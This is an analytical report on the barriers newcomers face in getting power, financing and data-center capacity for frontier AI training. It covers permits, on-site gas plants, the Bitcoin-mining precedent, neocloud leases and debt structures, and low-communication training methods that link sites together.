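Established developers can also outbid newcomers for early delivery of power plant equipment, because they earn more from each month of extra capacity. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt used only to serve customers could bring in up to $100 billion a year, enough to pay for its power plant in 20 days. Developers earn far less per gigawatt across their whole capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 works out at no more than about $23 billion a year per gigawatt, partly because it uses so much of its computing for research. At that rate, it could still cover the plant's cost in about three months. A newcomer with few customers would take much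 longer.

This advantage will shrink if manufacturers catch up with demand. SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2026 that developers had overcome the limits on turbine production far more easily than many had feared. It expects on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. But sites with their own plants need transformers and switchgear as much as grid-connected sites do.

Money helps less with permits. In most of the United States, a simple gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant faces a long federal review. With good pollution controls, a 250 MW plant running all year emits about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides, so a gigawatt plant would normally exceed the limit. The limit is much lower in areas with bad air. Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026) found four projects within five miles of the edge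 of one such area around Dallas.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which will serve OpenAI, shows how permits can delay even a rich company. The developer divided the site into two power plants and requested an emissions limit just under 250 tons for each. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In August, the state's supreme court paused the new permit process. The gas pipeline was also late, and Holbrook and colleagues expected no gas until April or May 2027.

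More on-site plants will increase competition for pipeline capacity. Anthropic warns in its share filing, which Hong quotes, that data centers will compete for the same gas in places where regulators allow on-site generation. Companies that reserve pipeline capacity early will then have an advantage, much as early applicants do in the grid queue.

Most of these problems are smaller for a company that only wants to train one model, because it can use a smaller site. At $5 billion per gigawatt, a plant for 45 MW of IT power would cost about $225 million, on top of $1.7 billion for the data center. The site would need about 60 MW of electricity, which a few dozen engines could supply. With the same pollution controls, they would emit about 58 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, well below the 250-ton limit but above the 25-ton limit that applies in Dallas and Houston.

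The plant could also operate with fewer spare engines, because a training run can pause and resume after a failure. Pandey and colleagues note that xAI and Crusoe avoided overbuilding their first plants for this reason.

On-site generation therefore makes it easier to train a first competitive model. It is less help to a newcomer that needs a gigawatt to keep up with the leaders' research.

### Could technology companies gain power over electricity?

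Technology companies are still far from controlling the US electricity supply. The on-site gas plants under construction for data centers have a combined capacity equal to about 2 percent of national peak demand, and several competing companies will use them. Companies also can't raise the price of grid electricity by withholding output from plants that aren't connected to the grid.

The risk is greater where local electricity is scarce. If a hyperscaler contracted for most of the output of a region's nuclear plants, other buyers there would have to rely on whatever was left until somebody added capacity. A company that could trade electricity might then also profit from high prices. Rules like the 30-minute one in Texas limit this control during emergencies, but they do not give newcomers a right to buy the electricity at other times.

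The Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental group, argues that on-site plants raise the price of gas and generators for everyone else. SemiAnalysis expects data centers to buy more than 50 GW of on-site generating equipment a year by 2029. That is about as much as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the three largest turbine makers, together plan to produce in a year.

Higher prices alone do not mean that anyone is raising rivals' costs on purpose. Anthropic's 1.7 GW purchase is only about 2 percent of the binding orders that Holbrook and colleagues track, and newcomers can buy from many other manufacturers, so it would probably fail Krattenmaker and Salop's first step. It would be more suspicious if a hyperscaler reserved several years of a manufacturer's output without having sites for it. Speculators have already ordered turbines this way, though they hope to resell them.

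Investors who own both data centers and power plants could also decide who gets electricity. In May 2026 DigitalBridge, which invests in data centers, agreed to buy ArcLight, a power investor, for up to $1.05 billion. ArcLight has more than 15 GW of projects in development, according to Enerdatics (2026). DigitalBridge could offer electricity from those projects to its own data center tenants first, and a newcomer renting elsewhere might never get to bid for it.

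## What does Bitcoin mining show about industries that run on cheap power?

Bitcoin mining is the nearest precedent for an industry that depends on electricity. In its early years, anyone with a home computer could mine, but companies with cheap power then took over. Many of them now earn more by renting their grid connections to AI companies than by mining, though none has become a frontier developer.

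### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Miners collect transactions into blocks and compete to add the next block by running machines that guess numbers until a guess passes a test. The winner receives new bitcoin and transaction fees. Every miner's bitcoin sells for the same price, so miners compete almost entirely on cost. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* found that electricity makes up more than 80 percent of miners' cash operating costs, at a median price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

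A Bitcoin miner who adds machines takes a larger share of a fixed total reward and leaves less for everyone else. Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty of the guessing every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), blocks took 11 minutes on average in the period that ended on November 14, 2026, so difficulty fell by 9.13 percent. The next 2,016 blocks took 13 days, so difficulty rose by 7.61 percent. That rise cut the earnings of every existing machine by about 7 percent.

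The reward for mining a block halves about every four years. It started at 50 bitcoin in 2009 and has been 3.125 since 2024. In *Bitcoin hashprice explained*, CoinLab expects the next halving in April 2028. To keep miners' income steady in dollars, the price of bitcoin would have to double every four years, or rise about 19 percent a year.

### One machine at two electricity prices

In *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, Belov (2026) worked out the daily earnings of two machines on December 6, 2026, when revenue per unit of computing power was at a record low. The newer machine, an Antminer S21 XP, earned $5.14 a day and used 87.5 kilowatt-hours. Its electricity cost $2.62 a day at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and $4.37 at 5 cents.

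The table extends his example to the next halving. It holds the price of bitcoin constant and leaves out transaction fees (under 1 percent of revenue), repairs and the cost of the machine.

| Situation | Daily revenue | Left after power at 3 cents | Left after power at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $5.14 | $2.52 | $0.77 |
| Just after a halving | $2.57 | −$0.05 | −$1.80 |
| After a quarter of all computing power leaves | $3.43 | $0.80 | −$0.95 |

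Just after the halving, both miners lose money, but the one paying 5 cents loses far more and switches off first. Once a quarter of the network's computing power has shut down, difficulty falls by a quarter and each remaining machine earns a third more. The miner paying 3 cents is then profitable again, but the other would still lose money if it switched back on.

Old machines, like expensive power, make it harder for miners to cover their electricity bills. Belov calculates that the S21 XP earns enough to pay for its electricity at up to 5.9 cents, but the older S19K Pro only at up to 3.5 cents. Some miners seem to have left. 채 (2026) reported in *채굴은 750만 달러 매출총손실, 임대는 마진 60%…코어사이언티픽이 채굴을 버리는 이유* that difficulty peaked at about 156 trillion in October 2025. In late November 2026, it was 7 percent lower.

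### How concentrated is mining?

Economic theory predicts that a few miners should dominate. *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (2018) found that even small differences in cost lead to a highly concentrated market. A simple model shows why. Miners share a fixed reward R in proportion to their computing power, and each chooses its size to maximise its own profit. If a miner runs q units out of a total of Q, at a cost of c per unit, its profit is Rq/Q − cq. Profit is highest when

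q/Q = 1 − c ÷ (R/Q).

R/Q is the revenue from one unit of computing power, so a miner whose costs are 80 percent of revenue ends up with 20 percent of the market, and one whose costs equal its revenue drops out.

Real mining companies are much smaller than this. MARA, one of the largest, mined 24.4 bitcoin a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026). That is about 5 percent of the roughly 450 that all miners receive each day. If no company is larger, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for mining companies cannot exceed about 540, far below the threshold for moderate concentration. The 49 companies in the Cambridge survey together had about 48 percent of the computing power, according to Digital Money Box's *Bitcoin Mining’s Sustainable Energy Usage Rises to 52%, Cambridge Study Finds*. The model probably overstates concentration because it lets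 a miner with cheap power expand indefinitely at the same cost, whereas a real site has a limited supply of cheap power.

Mining pools are more concentrated. A pool combines the guesses of many miners and divides the rewards, which gives small miners steadier income. In 2018, four pools verified a majority of transactions. But members keep their own machines and power contracts and can switch pools, so a large pool does not control much electricity.

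Most Bitcoin mining took place in China in 2018, and much of it moved abroad after China banned it in 2021. The United States accounted for 75.4 percent of the activity in the Cambridge survey and Canada for 7.1 percent, though Cambridge warns that the US share is probably too high because US companies were especially keen to respond. In an earlier map of mining within the United States, Cambridge Judge Business School placed 31 percent of the computing power in Georgia and suggested low-cost electricity and available hosting space as possible reasons.

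### Why AI companies outbid miners

Core Scientific, a US company that began as a Bitcoin miner, reports its mining and AI businesses separately. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $21.5 million in revenue from its own mining and spent $17.9 million of that on electricity (Core Scientific, 2026). After other costs, mining made a gross loss of $12.2 million. Colocation, or renting powered space to tenants who bring their own computers, brought in $136.7 million at a gross margin of 59 percent. That revenue includes $35.1 million that tenants reimbursed for electricity.

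Core Scientific does not say how many megawatts its mining used. At Cambridge's median electricity price, its power bill would pay for an average of about 180 MW. For colocation, the table divides tenants' fees by the 395 MW the company was billing for at the end of June. This understates the yearly fee per megawatt, because some of that capacity came into use partway through the quarter.

| Per megawatt, at a yearly rate | Own mining | AI colocation |
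|---|---|---|
| Revenue, without reimbursed electricity | $474,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Electricity that Core Scientific pays for itself | $393,000 | None |
| Left after electricity | $81,000 | $1,000,000 |

By this estimate, a megawatt rented to an AI tenant brings in about 12 times as much, after electricity costs, as a megawatt used for mining. The megawatts billed to tenants probably exclude the power used for cooling. If cooling and other overhead add 40 percent to the power used, the tenants' fees come to about $710,000 for each megawatt drawn from the grid, which is still almost nine times the figure for mining.

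The newest leases may bring in even more. Core Scientific expects over $14 billion from 15-year agreements with the chip designer AMD for about 530 MW, or roughly $1.8 million per megawatt a year. By Core Scientific's own measure, the existing capacity it rents to CoreWeave brings in about $1.4 million per megawatt. Yearly rent increases in the AMD contracts could explain part of the difference.

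Land with access to grid power is now valuable even before anyone builds on it. Core Scientific paid about $233 million for land and power in Texas that should support about 430 MW, with full power by 2029, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). That is about $540,000 per megawatt, or $540 million per gigawatt, which is roughly what a gigawatt of servers costs for each month it sits idle. A company with chips waiting for power could therefore justify this price if the site let it start about a month sooner.

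Other miners have also decided to move into AI. By November 2026, listed miners earned a third of their revenue from it (Daodu, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI*). PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports that CleanSpark signed a $6.6 billion AI lease and that few large miners still focus on Bitcoin alone. Core Scientific plans to stop mining by the end of 2026. By the third quarter, colocation made up 92 percent of its revenue (Chowdhary, 2026, *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*).

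### Converting a mine

A Bitcoin mine can be little more than a metal shed with fans, and if the power fails, the owner loses some income. AI tenants pack far more computing into each rack, so they usually need liquid cooling, and they also want backup power and fast fibre links. They can use a mine's land, substation and grid connection, but often not its building. Core Scientific had to restate its accounts partly because of how it had treated assets due for demolition, according to TheEnergyMag's *Core Scientific Reports Q4 2025 Net Income of $216 Million*.

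New buildings are expensive. Core Scientific's capital spending was $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent another $985 million in the third quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Its long-term debt rose from $1.1 billion to $4.3 billion in six months. At Epoch AI's rate of $12 million per megawatt without servers, $1.4 million per megawatt a year would take more than eight years to cover the cost, before staff and interest, so a former miner depends on long leases.

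Conversion can also run late. Core Scientific aimed to have 250 MW ready for billing by the end of 2025, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). In early March 2026 it had connected about 350 MW but was billing for just under 200 MW. The electricity had arrived before the data halls were ready for tenants. The company passed 250 MW in the second quarter, months late, and reached 485 MW by the end of September. MARA has told investors that two data center leases it hoped to sign could slip into 2027.

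Even with delays, converting a mining site can be much faster than waiting for a new grid connection in a place like central Ohio. Core Scientific added 260 MW of billed capacity between March and September 2026, enough to power more than five simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each on H100s.

### CoreWeave's failed merger

CoreWeave, a neocloud that also started as a cryptocurrency miner, tried to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, in July 2025. It offered about $9 billion in shares for the company, which had more than a gigawatt of operational capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Core Scientific shareholders dismiss $9B CoreWeave deal over valuation worries* (2025). CoinDesk (2025) reported that the purchase would have saved CoreWeave roughly $10 billion in future rent.

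Core Scientific's shareholders rejected CoreWeave's takeover offer on October 30, 2025. The offer was 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each Core Scientific share. Based on share prices in Bloomberg's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025), that was worth about $17 just before the vote, while a Core Scientific share traded at about $21. Investors apparently expected the company to earn more on its own, or hoped for a better bid.

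The vote against the merger left the sites with a landlord that could rent to CoreWeave's competitors, and AMD became a tenant the following year. AMD also reportedly has the right to reserve about 1.9 GW more, so newcomers gained less than they might have. Several other former miners rent out similar sites, so even a successful merger might not have raised rivals' costs much.

### How well does the comparison fit?

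Mining is a poor guide to how the price of electricity affects AI. The S21 XP, a bitcoin mining machine, earned 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in December 2026, so its owner would lose money paying more than that for electricity. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up to $3.20 per kilowatt-hour, about 50 times as much, so a few extra cents for electricity would hardly matter. An AI company can also attract customers at a higher price by offering a better model, whereas miners all produce the same bitcoin.

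Bitcoin mining also allows a newcomer to start much smaller than frontier AI does. Someone can still buy one machine and join a mining pool the same day, though they will probably lose money at household electricity prices. Because mining is easy to enter but hard to survive in, its history cannot show how many frontier developers the market will support.

The advantage of having secured power early does carry over to AI. Miners chose sites for cheap electricity, and those sites became valuable when AI companies could not get new connections fast enough. Most of the miners that moved into AI became landlords, including TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which have leased sites for Anthropic's use. IREN runs its own AI cloud, which earned about $200 million in the third quarter of 2026, but it still sells computing to others. To become frontier developers, these companies would have had to buy servers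 costing more than twice as much as the buildings, hire researchers, and compete with the tenants whose rent pays their debts.

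## Do neoclouds and energy-first developers open the frontier to newcomers?

Neoclouds and energy-first developers can let a company reach gigawatt scale without its own grid connection or great wealth. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was under $9 billion. By August 2026, lenders had committed nearly $50 billion. But Google and Broadcom carry part of the risk on about 90% of the debt. A newcomer without such a backer has to pay either much higher interest or its landlord in advance.

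### Two business models

Neoclouds borrow money to buy their chips and often lease the data centers that house them. Energy-first developers need a tenant whose lease is strong enough for banks to finance the building.

Neoclouds earn more per megawatt than developers that lease powered space, but they take more risk. CoreWeave's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $9 million for each megawatt it was running, while Core Scientific gets between $1 million and $1.8 million a year per megawatt of powered space. But CoreWeave also has to buy servers, which cost about $26 million per megawatt and could lose their value. So far they have kept it. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that, according to CoreWeave's managers, older chips rented for 30 to 50 percent more than in the previous quarter.

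The table shows capacity in late 2026. Contracted figures include capacity that is already running.

| Company | Starts from | Operating | Contracted or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Chips | Over 1.7 GW | Over 4.6 GW |
| Nebius | Chips | About 0.2–0.4 GW | 4 GW, with a target of 5 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Fluidstack | Leases on whole data centers | – | 1.43 GW for Anthropic |
| Crusoe | Land and power | 0.82 GW of IT power at Abilene | 1.2 GW of facility power at Abilene |
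| Fermi America | Land and power | None | 0.22 GW in its first phase |

The operating figure for Nebius, an Amsterdam company that split from the Russian internet group Yandex in 2024, is an estimate based on its third-quarter revenue of $981 million. Earning that much would take about 160 MW at the prices in Nebius's newest contracts, or about 430 MW at CoreWeave's average.

### Late buildings and lost tenants

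CoreWeave signs contracts for power much faster than it can bring that power online. In the third quarter of 2026, it added more than 900 MW of contracts but only about 200 MW of running capacity. Its running capacity grew by about 1.1 GW over the year, from 590 MW. At that pace, it would need more than two and a half years to bring online the 2.9 GW it has contracted but isn't yet running.

Neoclouds also depend on other companies to build their data centers. Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* reports that CoreWeave cut its planned 2025 capital spending by about 40 percent because one outside developer was late with one data center. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reported that some of the sites Nebius rents, including later stages of a New Jersey project, have slipped to the first half of 2027.

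Crusoe has come closer to its schedule. In December 2025, The Information reported that Crusoe expected to have 1.2 GW at Abilene by mid-2026. In November, 824 MW of IT power was running there, or about 1.0 to 1.15 GW including cooling and other overhead. Growth beyond the first eight buildings must wait several years for new transmission lines unless Crusoe generates more power on site.

Fermi America, which plans a huge gas and nuclear campus in West Texas, has had more trouble finding tenants. In December 2025, its first prospective tenant pulled out of a $150 million deal to help fund construction. Fermi (2026) announced in August that TensorWave would instead lease 222 MW from the second half of 2027, and that the two companies hoped to expand to more than 650 MW. AMD then agreed to provide credit support for that first data center, according to ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить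 колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026). The TensorWave lease has since fallen through.

An energy-first developer in this position has no other business to pay its debts, so it needs, even more than a hyperscaler would, a tenant that lenders trust. That makes it a less natural partner for a start-up that needs power than it might seem.

### Five sites for Anthropic

Fluidstack, a neocloud, is leasing five data centers on Anthropic's behalf. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced the debt that finances them. Together the sites will have 1.43 GW of IT power, about as much as Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

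| Site | Sponsor | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
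| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

The sponsor is the developer that provides the land, power connection and permits and manages construction. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are former Bitcoin miners. Anthropic and Fluidstack can build at five sites at once by using several sponsors, instead of waiting for one company to find and connect them all.

At Epoch AI's usual rate of $12 million per megawatt, excluding servers, the debt would cover 65 to 71 percent of the cost of the first three sites, and the sponsors would have to fund the rest. River Bend and Meridian Arc borrowed more than $12 million per megawatt, so either they are unusually expensive or their loans also cover other costs, such as interest during construction.

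At each site, a separate project company borrows the money and owns the building. The payments then run as follows:

1. Lenders pay for construction before the site earns anything.
2. As each part of the data center is ready, Anthropic starts paying Fluidstack for the space and for help with running it.
3. Fluidstack pays rent to the project company.
4. The project company uses the rent to pay interest and repay its lenders.

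If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. The details vary by site. At Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. Fluidstack's first lease there runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options.

Google's promise takes effect only when a lease begins, so it does not cover construction. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to pay for finishing the buildings. This may be one reason the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent interest despite Google's support. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its promise, and it also benefits when more data centers use its chips.

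### The $34.5 billion chip lease

Anthropic is financing the chips separately. Investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of systems based on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The investors pay in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid around $24 billion by summer 2027.

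Two senior classes of investors have the first claim on Anthropic's payments and on the equipment. One lent $6 billion at 1 percentage point above the yield on US government bonds, and the other lent $24 billion at 5.75 percent. A third, junior class lent $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent and gets repaid only after the other two.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Sale proceeds go to investors in order of seniority. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall for the senior classes, reportedly up to $29 billion, but makes no such promise to the junior class.

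The senior debt pays 5.75 percent and the junior debt 8.5 percent, but Broadcom's promise explains only part of that 2.75-point gap, because the senior lenders are also repaid first. Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the equipment sold for $25 billion. The senior lenders would recover all $30 billion they were owed with Broadcom's support, and would lose $5 billion, or 17 percent of their money, without it. The junior lenders would lose everything in either case, so the senior lenders would accept a lower rate even if Broadcom were not involved.

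Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as an upper limit on what the backstop is worth to investors. That limit is $660 million a year on the $24 billion class. The interest rates don't show whether investors would have lent $30 billion at all without Broadcom, which matters more to a newcomer.

### What credit costs without a guarantor

CoreWeave shows how much more a company pays when it borrows on its own credit. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the company had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026 and paid $846 million in interest that quarter, more than its operating income of $207 million. Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that the yields on some of its bonds had recently passed 16 percent.

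| Debt | What lenders rely on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chips, larger senior class | First claim on the equipment, Anthropic's payments, Broadcom | 5.75% |
| CoreWeave's planned new loan | Contracts with customers | 7–7.5% |
| Lake Mariner | The building, Fluidstack's rent, Google | 7.75% |
| Anthropic's chips, junior class | Anthropic's payments, second claim on the equipment | 8.5% |
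| Some CoreWeave bonds | CoreWeave itself | Over 16% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the loans differ in length and date, and the last figure is the yield at which existing bonds traded. The range is still wide enough to matter. A site with 27 MW of IT power, enough for one training run of 10²⁶ operations on GB200 chips, costs about $1 billion. A company that borrowed the whole amount would pay $59 million a year in interest at 5.75 percent and $164 million at 16 percent.

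Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The $4.5 billion junior class supports this, since its investors accepted direct exposure to Anthropic. But the conclusion is about companies already at the frontier. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and investors who signed in the spring may have expected much of that growth. A start-up could not offer investors the same evidence of growing revenue.

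Credit has also become harder to get since Epoch AI published its analysis in August. Investors worried about rising interest rates, and CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40 percent in about a month in the autumn. CoreWeave has said it will not issue more unsecured parent-company debt at current yields through 2027.

### Guarantors and rivals

Google's guarantee of Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner supports Anthropic, which competes with Google. If Fluidstack defaulted, Google could take over the lease and use the building itself. If Anthropic's failure caused the default, Google would then have more electricity and one fewer frontier competitor.

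Google may soon have a similar role at a larger site. *Anthropic Can't Self-Fund Infrastructure Despite a $965 Billion Valuation* (Park, 2026) summarised July press reports that Google was negotiating to guarantee billions of dollars of lease and power payments for Anthropic's planned 1.6 GW campus in Hubbard, Texas. Google would receive 20 percent of the data center and power project. It already owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, so it has reasons to want the company to succeed, but as a competitor it also has reasons to want Anthropic to stay behind.

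Companies other than Google can also act as guarantors, so Google can't decide alone who reaches gigawatt scale. Nvidia supports OpenAI's lease in Ohio, Broadcom supports Anthropic's chips, and AMD tried to help Fermi. Chip suppliers gain from having more developers to sell to, which gives them a motive Google lacks for backing newcomers. Charles Fisher, the finance chief of the neocloud Lambda, said on a panel that Nvidia wants to do business with "the next Anthropic and OpenAI", according to a write-up that The Information published as partner content.

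So far, most of the large guarantees have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion lease as the first deal on a platform that could support more than 20 GW for frontier developers through 2028, and they name Anthropic and OpenAI as the customers. A newcomer might get a smaller guarantee from a chip supplier trying to take business from Nvidia, but would probably have to commit to using that supplier's chips.

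### Who the tenants are

The largest neoclouds rent heavily to companies that are already large. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* lists 2025 CoreWeave contracts worth up to $14.2 billion with Meta and $6.5 billion with OpenAI. Nebius has long-term agreements with Microsoft and Meta. Fluidstack's five sites are for Anthropic, and OpenAI is a customer of TensorWave and, through Oracle, of Crusoe.

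CoreWeave depends less on its biggest customers than it used to. Its two largest customers provided 30 and 24 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). A year earlier, a single customer provided 67 percent. Nebius's largest customer accounts for 33 percent of its revenue. Neither company names these customers in its filings, so outsiders cannot match the shares to particular AI developers.

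The remaining 46 percent of CoreWeave's revenue came from customers that each provided less than 10 percent. If their share of power matched their share of revenue, they together used about 740 MW, enough for 16 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations on H100s. Developers outside the leading five probably get less power than that, because some of these customers may be leading developers with small contracts, and many others run finished models or sell software instead of training general-purpose models.

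New customers get much less power. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue was $2.3 billion higher than a year earlier, and about 90 percent of the increase came from existing customers. New customers therefore brought in about $230 million, or 6 percent of the quarter's revenue. By the same rough conversion, that corresponds to 100 MW for all of CoreWeave's new customers, in every line of business.

Nebius may have more room for small customers because of an unusual deal with Meta. Nebius's chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, told the panel that Meta has committed to buying any chip capacity that Nebius doesn't sell to others. Nebius can therefore borrow on the strength of Meta's credit and still offer the capacity to start-ups first. This arrangement helps newcomers more than an ordinary lease to Meta would, though Meta still gets any capacity they can't afford.

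### What a smaller developer can rent

Renting a large block of chips for three months is difficult. At CoreWeave, 98 percent of revenue comes from customers who have committed in advance. The other 2 percent corresponds to about 32 MW, less than the 45 MW that one training run of 10²⁶ operations needs on H100s.

A smaller developer can more realistically sign a contract for a year or longer. In the second quarter of 2026, Nebius signed four contracts worth over $1 billion each on average, at $20 million to $25 million per megawatt, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026). If that price covers one year, $1 billion buys 40 to 50 MW for one year or 13 to 17 MW for three. Nebius is therefore willing to sell capacity in blocks about the size needed for one training run.

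By the third quarter, the price had risen above $25 million per megawatt a year, and the contracts Nebius uses for comparison last one to three years. At $25 million, 27 MW of GB200 chips would cost about $675 million for a year, compared with $166 million for ninety days. A newcomer that signed for a year could use the remaining nine months for experiments, further training runs or serving customers, but it would need enough money for the full year.

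A newcomer might also have to pay most of that money before the chips arrive. In the second quarter, customers' prepayments covered 50 to 60 percent of what Nebius had to spend to fulfil their contracts. In the third, they covered more than 100 percent on contracts that met certain criteria, ServerNews reported. Nebius expects revenue from such contracts to repay its spending in about 19 months, which implies a cost of roughly $40 million per megawatt. On these terms, a newcomer would have to pay about $1.1 billion in advance for 27 MW and sign for at least 19 months.

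The prepayment is about what it would cost to build a 27 MW site, and Nebius would keep the equipment when the contract ended. The customer is mainly paying to get computing sooner. Hyperscalers can make such payments out of profits, and a start-up that has raised several billion dollars could make one too. Everyone else would no longer need good credit, but they would need the cash upfront.

CoreWeave is moving in the same direction. It expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results, and its chief executive said customers and hardware partners would supply most of the capital it needs in 2027. It has also arranged a $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter contracts, which may make such contracts easier for newcomers to get. But it raised prices by about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter, nearly 38 percent in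 total.

Customers with older long-term contracts generally avoid these increases. CoreWeave's average of $9 million per megawatt is little more than a third of what Nebius charges in new deals. Newer chips and different ways of counting megawatts probably explain part of the gap. The rest is a higher price paid by customers who did not sign before the shortage, which is a barrier to entry.

Developers that need only a few chips have more choice. Lambda's public cloud has more than 10,000 customers, who provide about a third of the company's revenue. A start-up could test its methods on small models there, then use the results to persuade investors or a chip supplier to back a larger lease.

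## Can several smaller sites replace one gigawatt site?

Data centers in different places can train one model together if private fibre connects them, and the fibre costs little compared with the buildings and chips. Linking sites mainly helps companies that already have grid connections in many places. Small groups can also pool computers over ordinary internet connections, but by 2026 the largest model trained that way had used only about 1/200 as much computation as a 10²⁶-operation run.

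### Why training chips sit close together

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers divide the work in several ways, usually all at once:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes different training data.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer of the model.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along.

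Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links because the chips must combine their results within every layer. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a chip in the company's Fairwater data centers can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the 71 others in its rack, but only 800 gigabits a second, 18 times less, with chips in other racks. The buildings have two storeys partly to keep the cables short.

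Data parallelism copes best with distance, because the copies exchange data only once per training step. With several sites, a step works like this:

1. Each site runs its share of a batch of training data through its copy of the model.
2. It calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors.
3. The sites add up their gradients. In a common method called ring all-reduce, each site passes partial sums to its neighbours in a ring until every site has the total.
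4. Every site makes the same changes to its copy, so the next step starts from identical models.

If one site is late, the chips at all the others sit idle.

### How much data has to move

A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so at two bytes per number, each exchange for a model with one trillion parameters is 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes to send them, and how much time the exchanges would add to a whole training run if training paused during each one. It assumes 235,000 steps, the number DeepSeek-V3 took according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

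| Connection | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Private fibre, 100 terabits a second | 0.16 seconds | 10 hours |
| Business internet, 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 12 years |
| Slower internet, 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 119 years |
| Typical home upload, 60 megabits a second | 3.1 days | About 2,000 years |

Distance matters much less than bandwidth. A signal in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so it crosses 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds.

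### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a way around the bandwidth problem. Each site starts with the same parameters θ and trains alone for H steps, which gives site m its own version, θₘ. Each site then sends the difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and the sites average these differences. Subtracting the average from θ would produce the average of all the models. DiLoCo gets much better results by adding momentum, which carries each update partly in the direction of earlier ones.

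With H = 500, the sites exchange data 500 times less often, but each exchange is as large as before. If a step takes 5 seconds, 500 steps take 42 minutes, and exchanging a trillion parameters at 1 gigabit a second would then leave the chips idle for 4.4 hours.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. The same exchange, spread evenly over those 42 minutes, needs a connection of only 6.4 gigabits a second. Rounding each number to 4 bits would reduce the required speed to 1.6 gigabits a second.

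SparseLoCo, developed by another group, compresses the updates further. It sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounds them to 2 bits, and saves the remainder for later rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes each update 146 times smaller than one containing every change in full. A site with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could then upload its update for a trillion-parameter model in under four minutes, though it would also have to download the other sites' updates.

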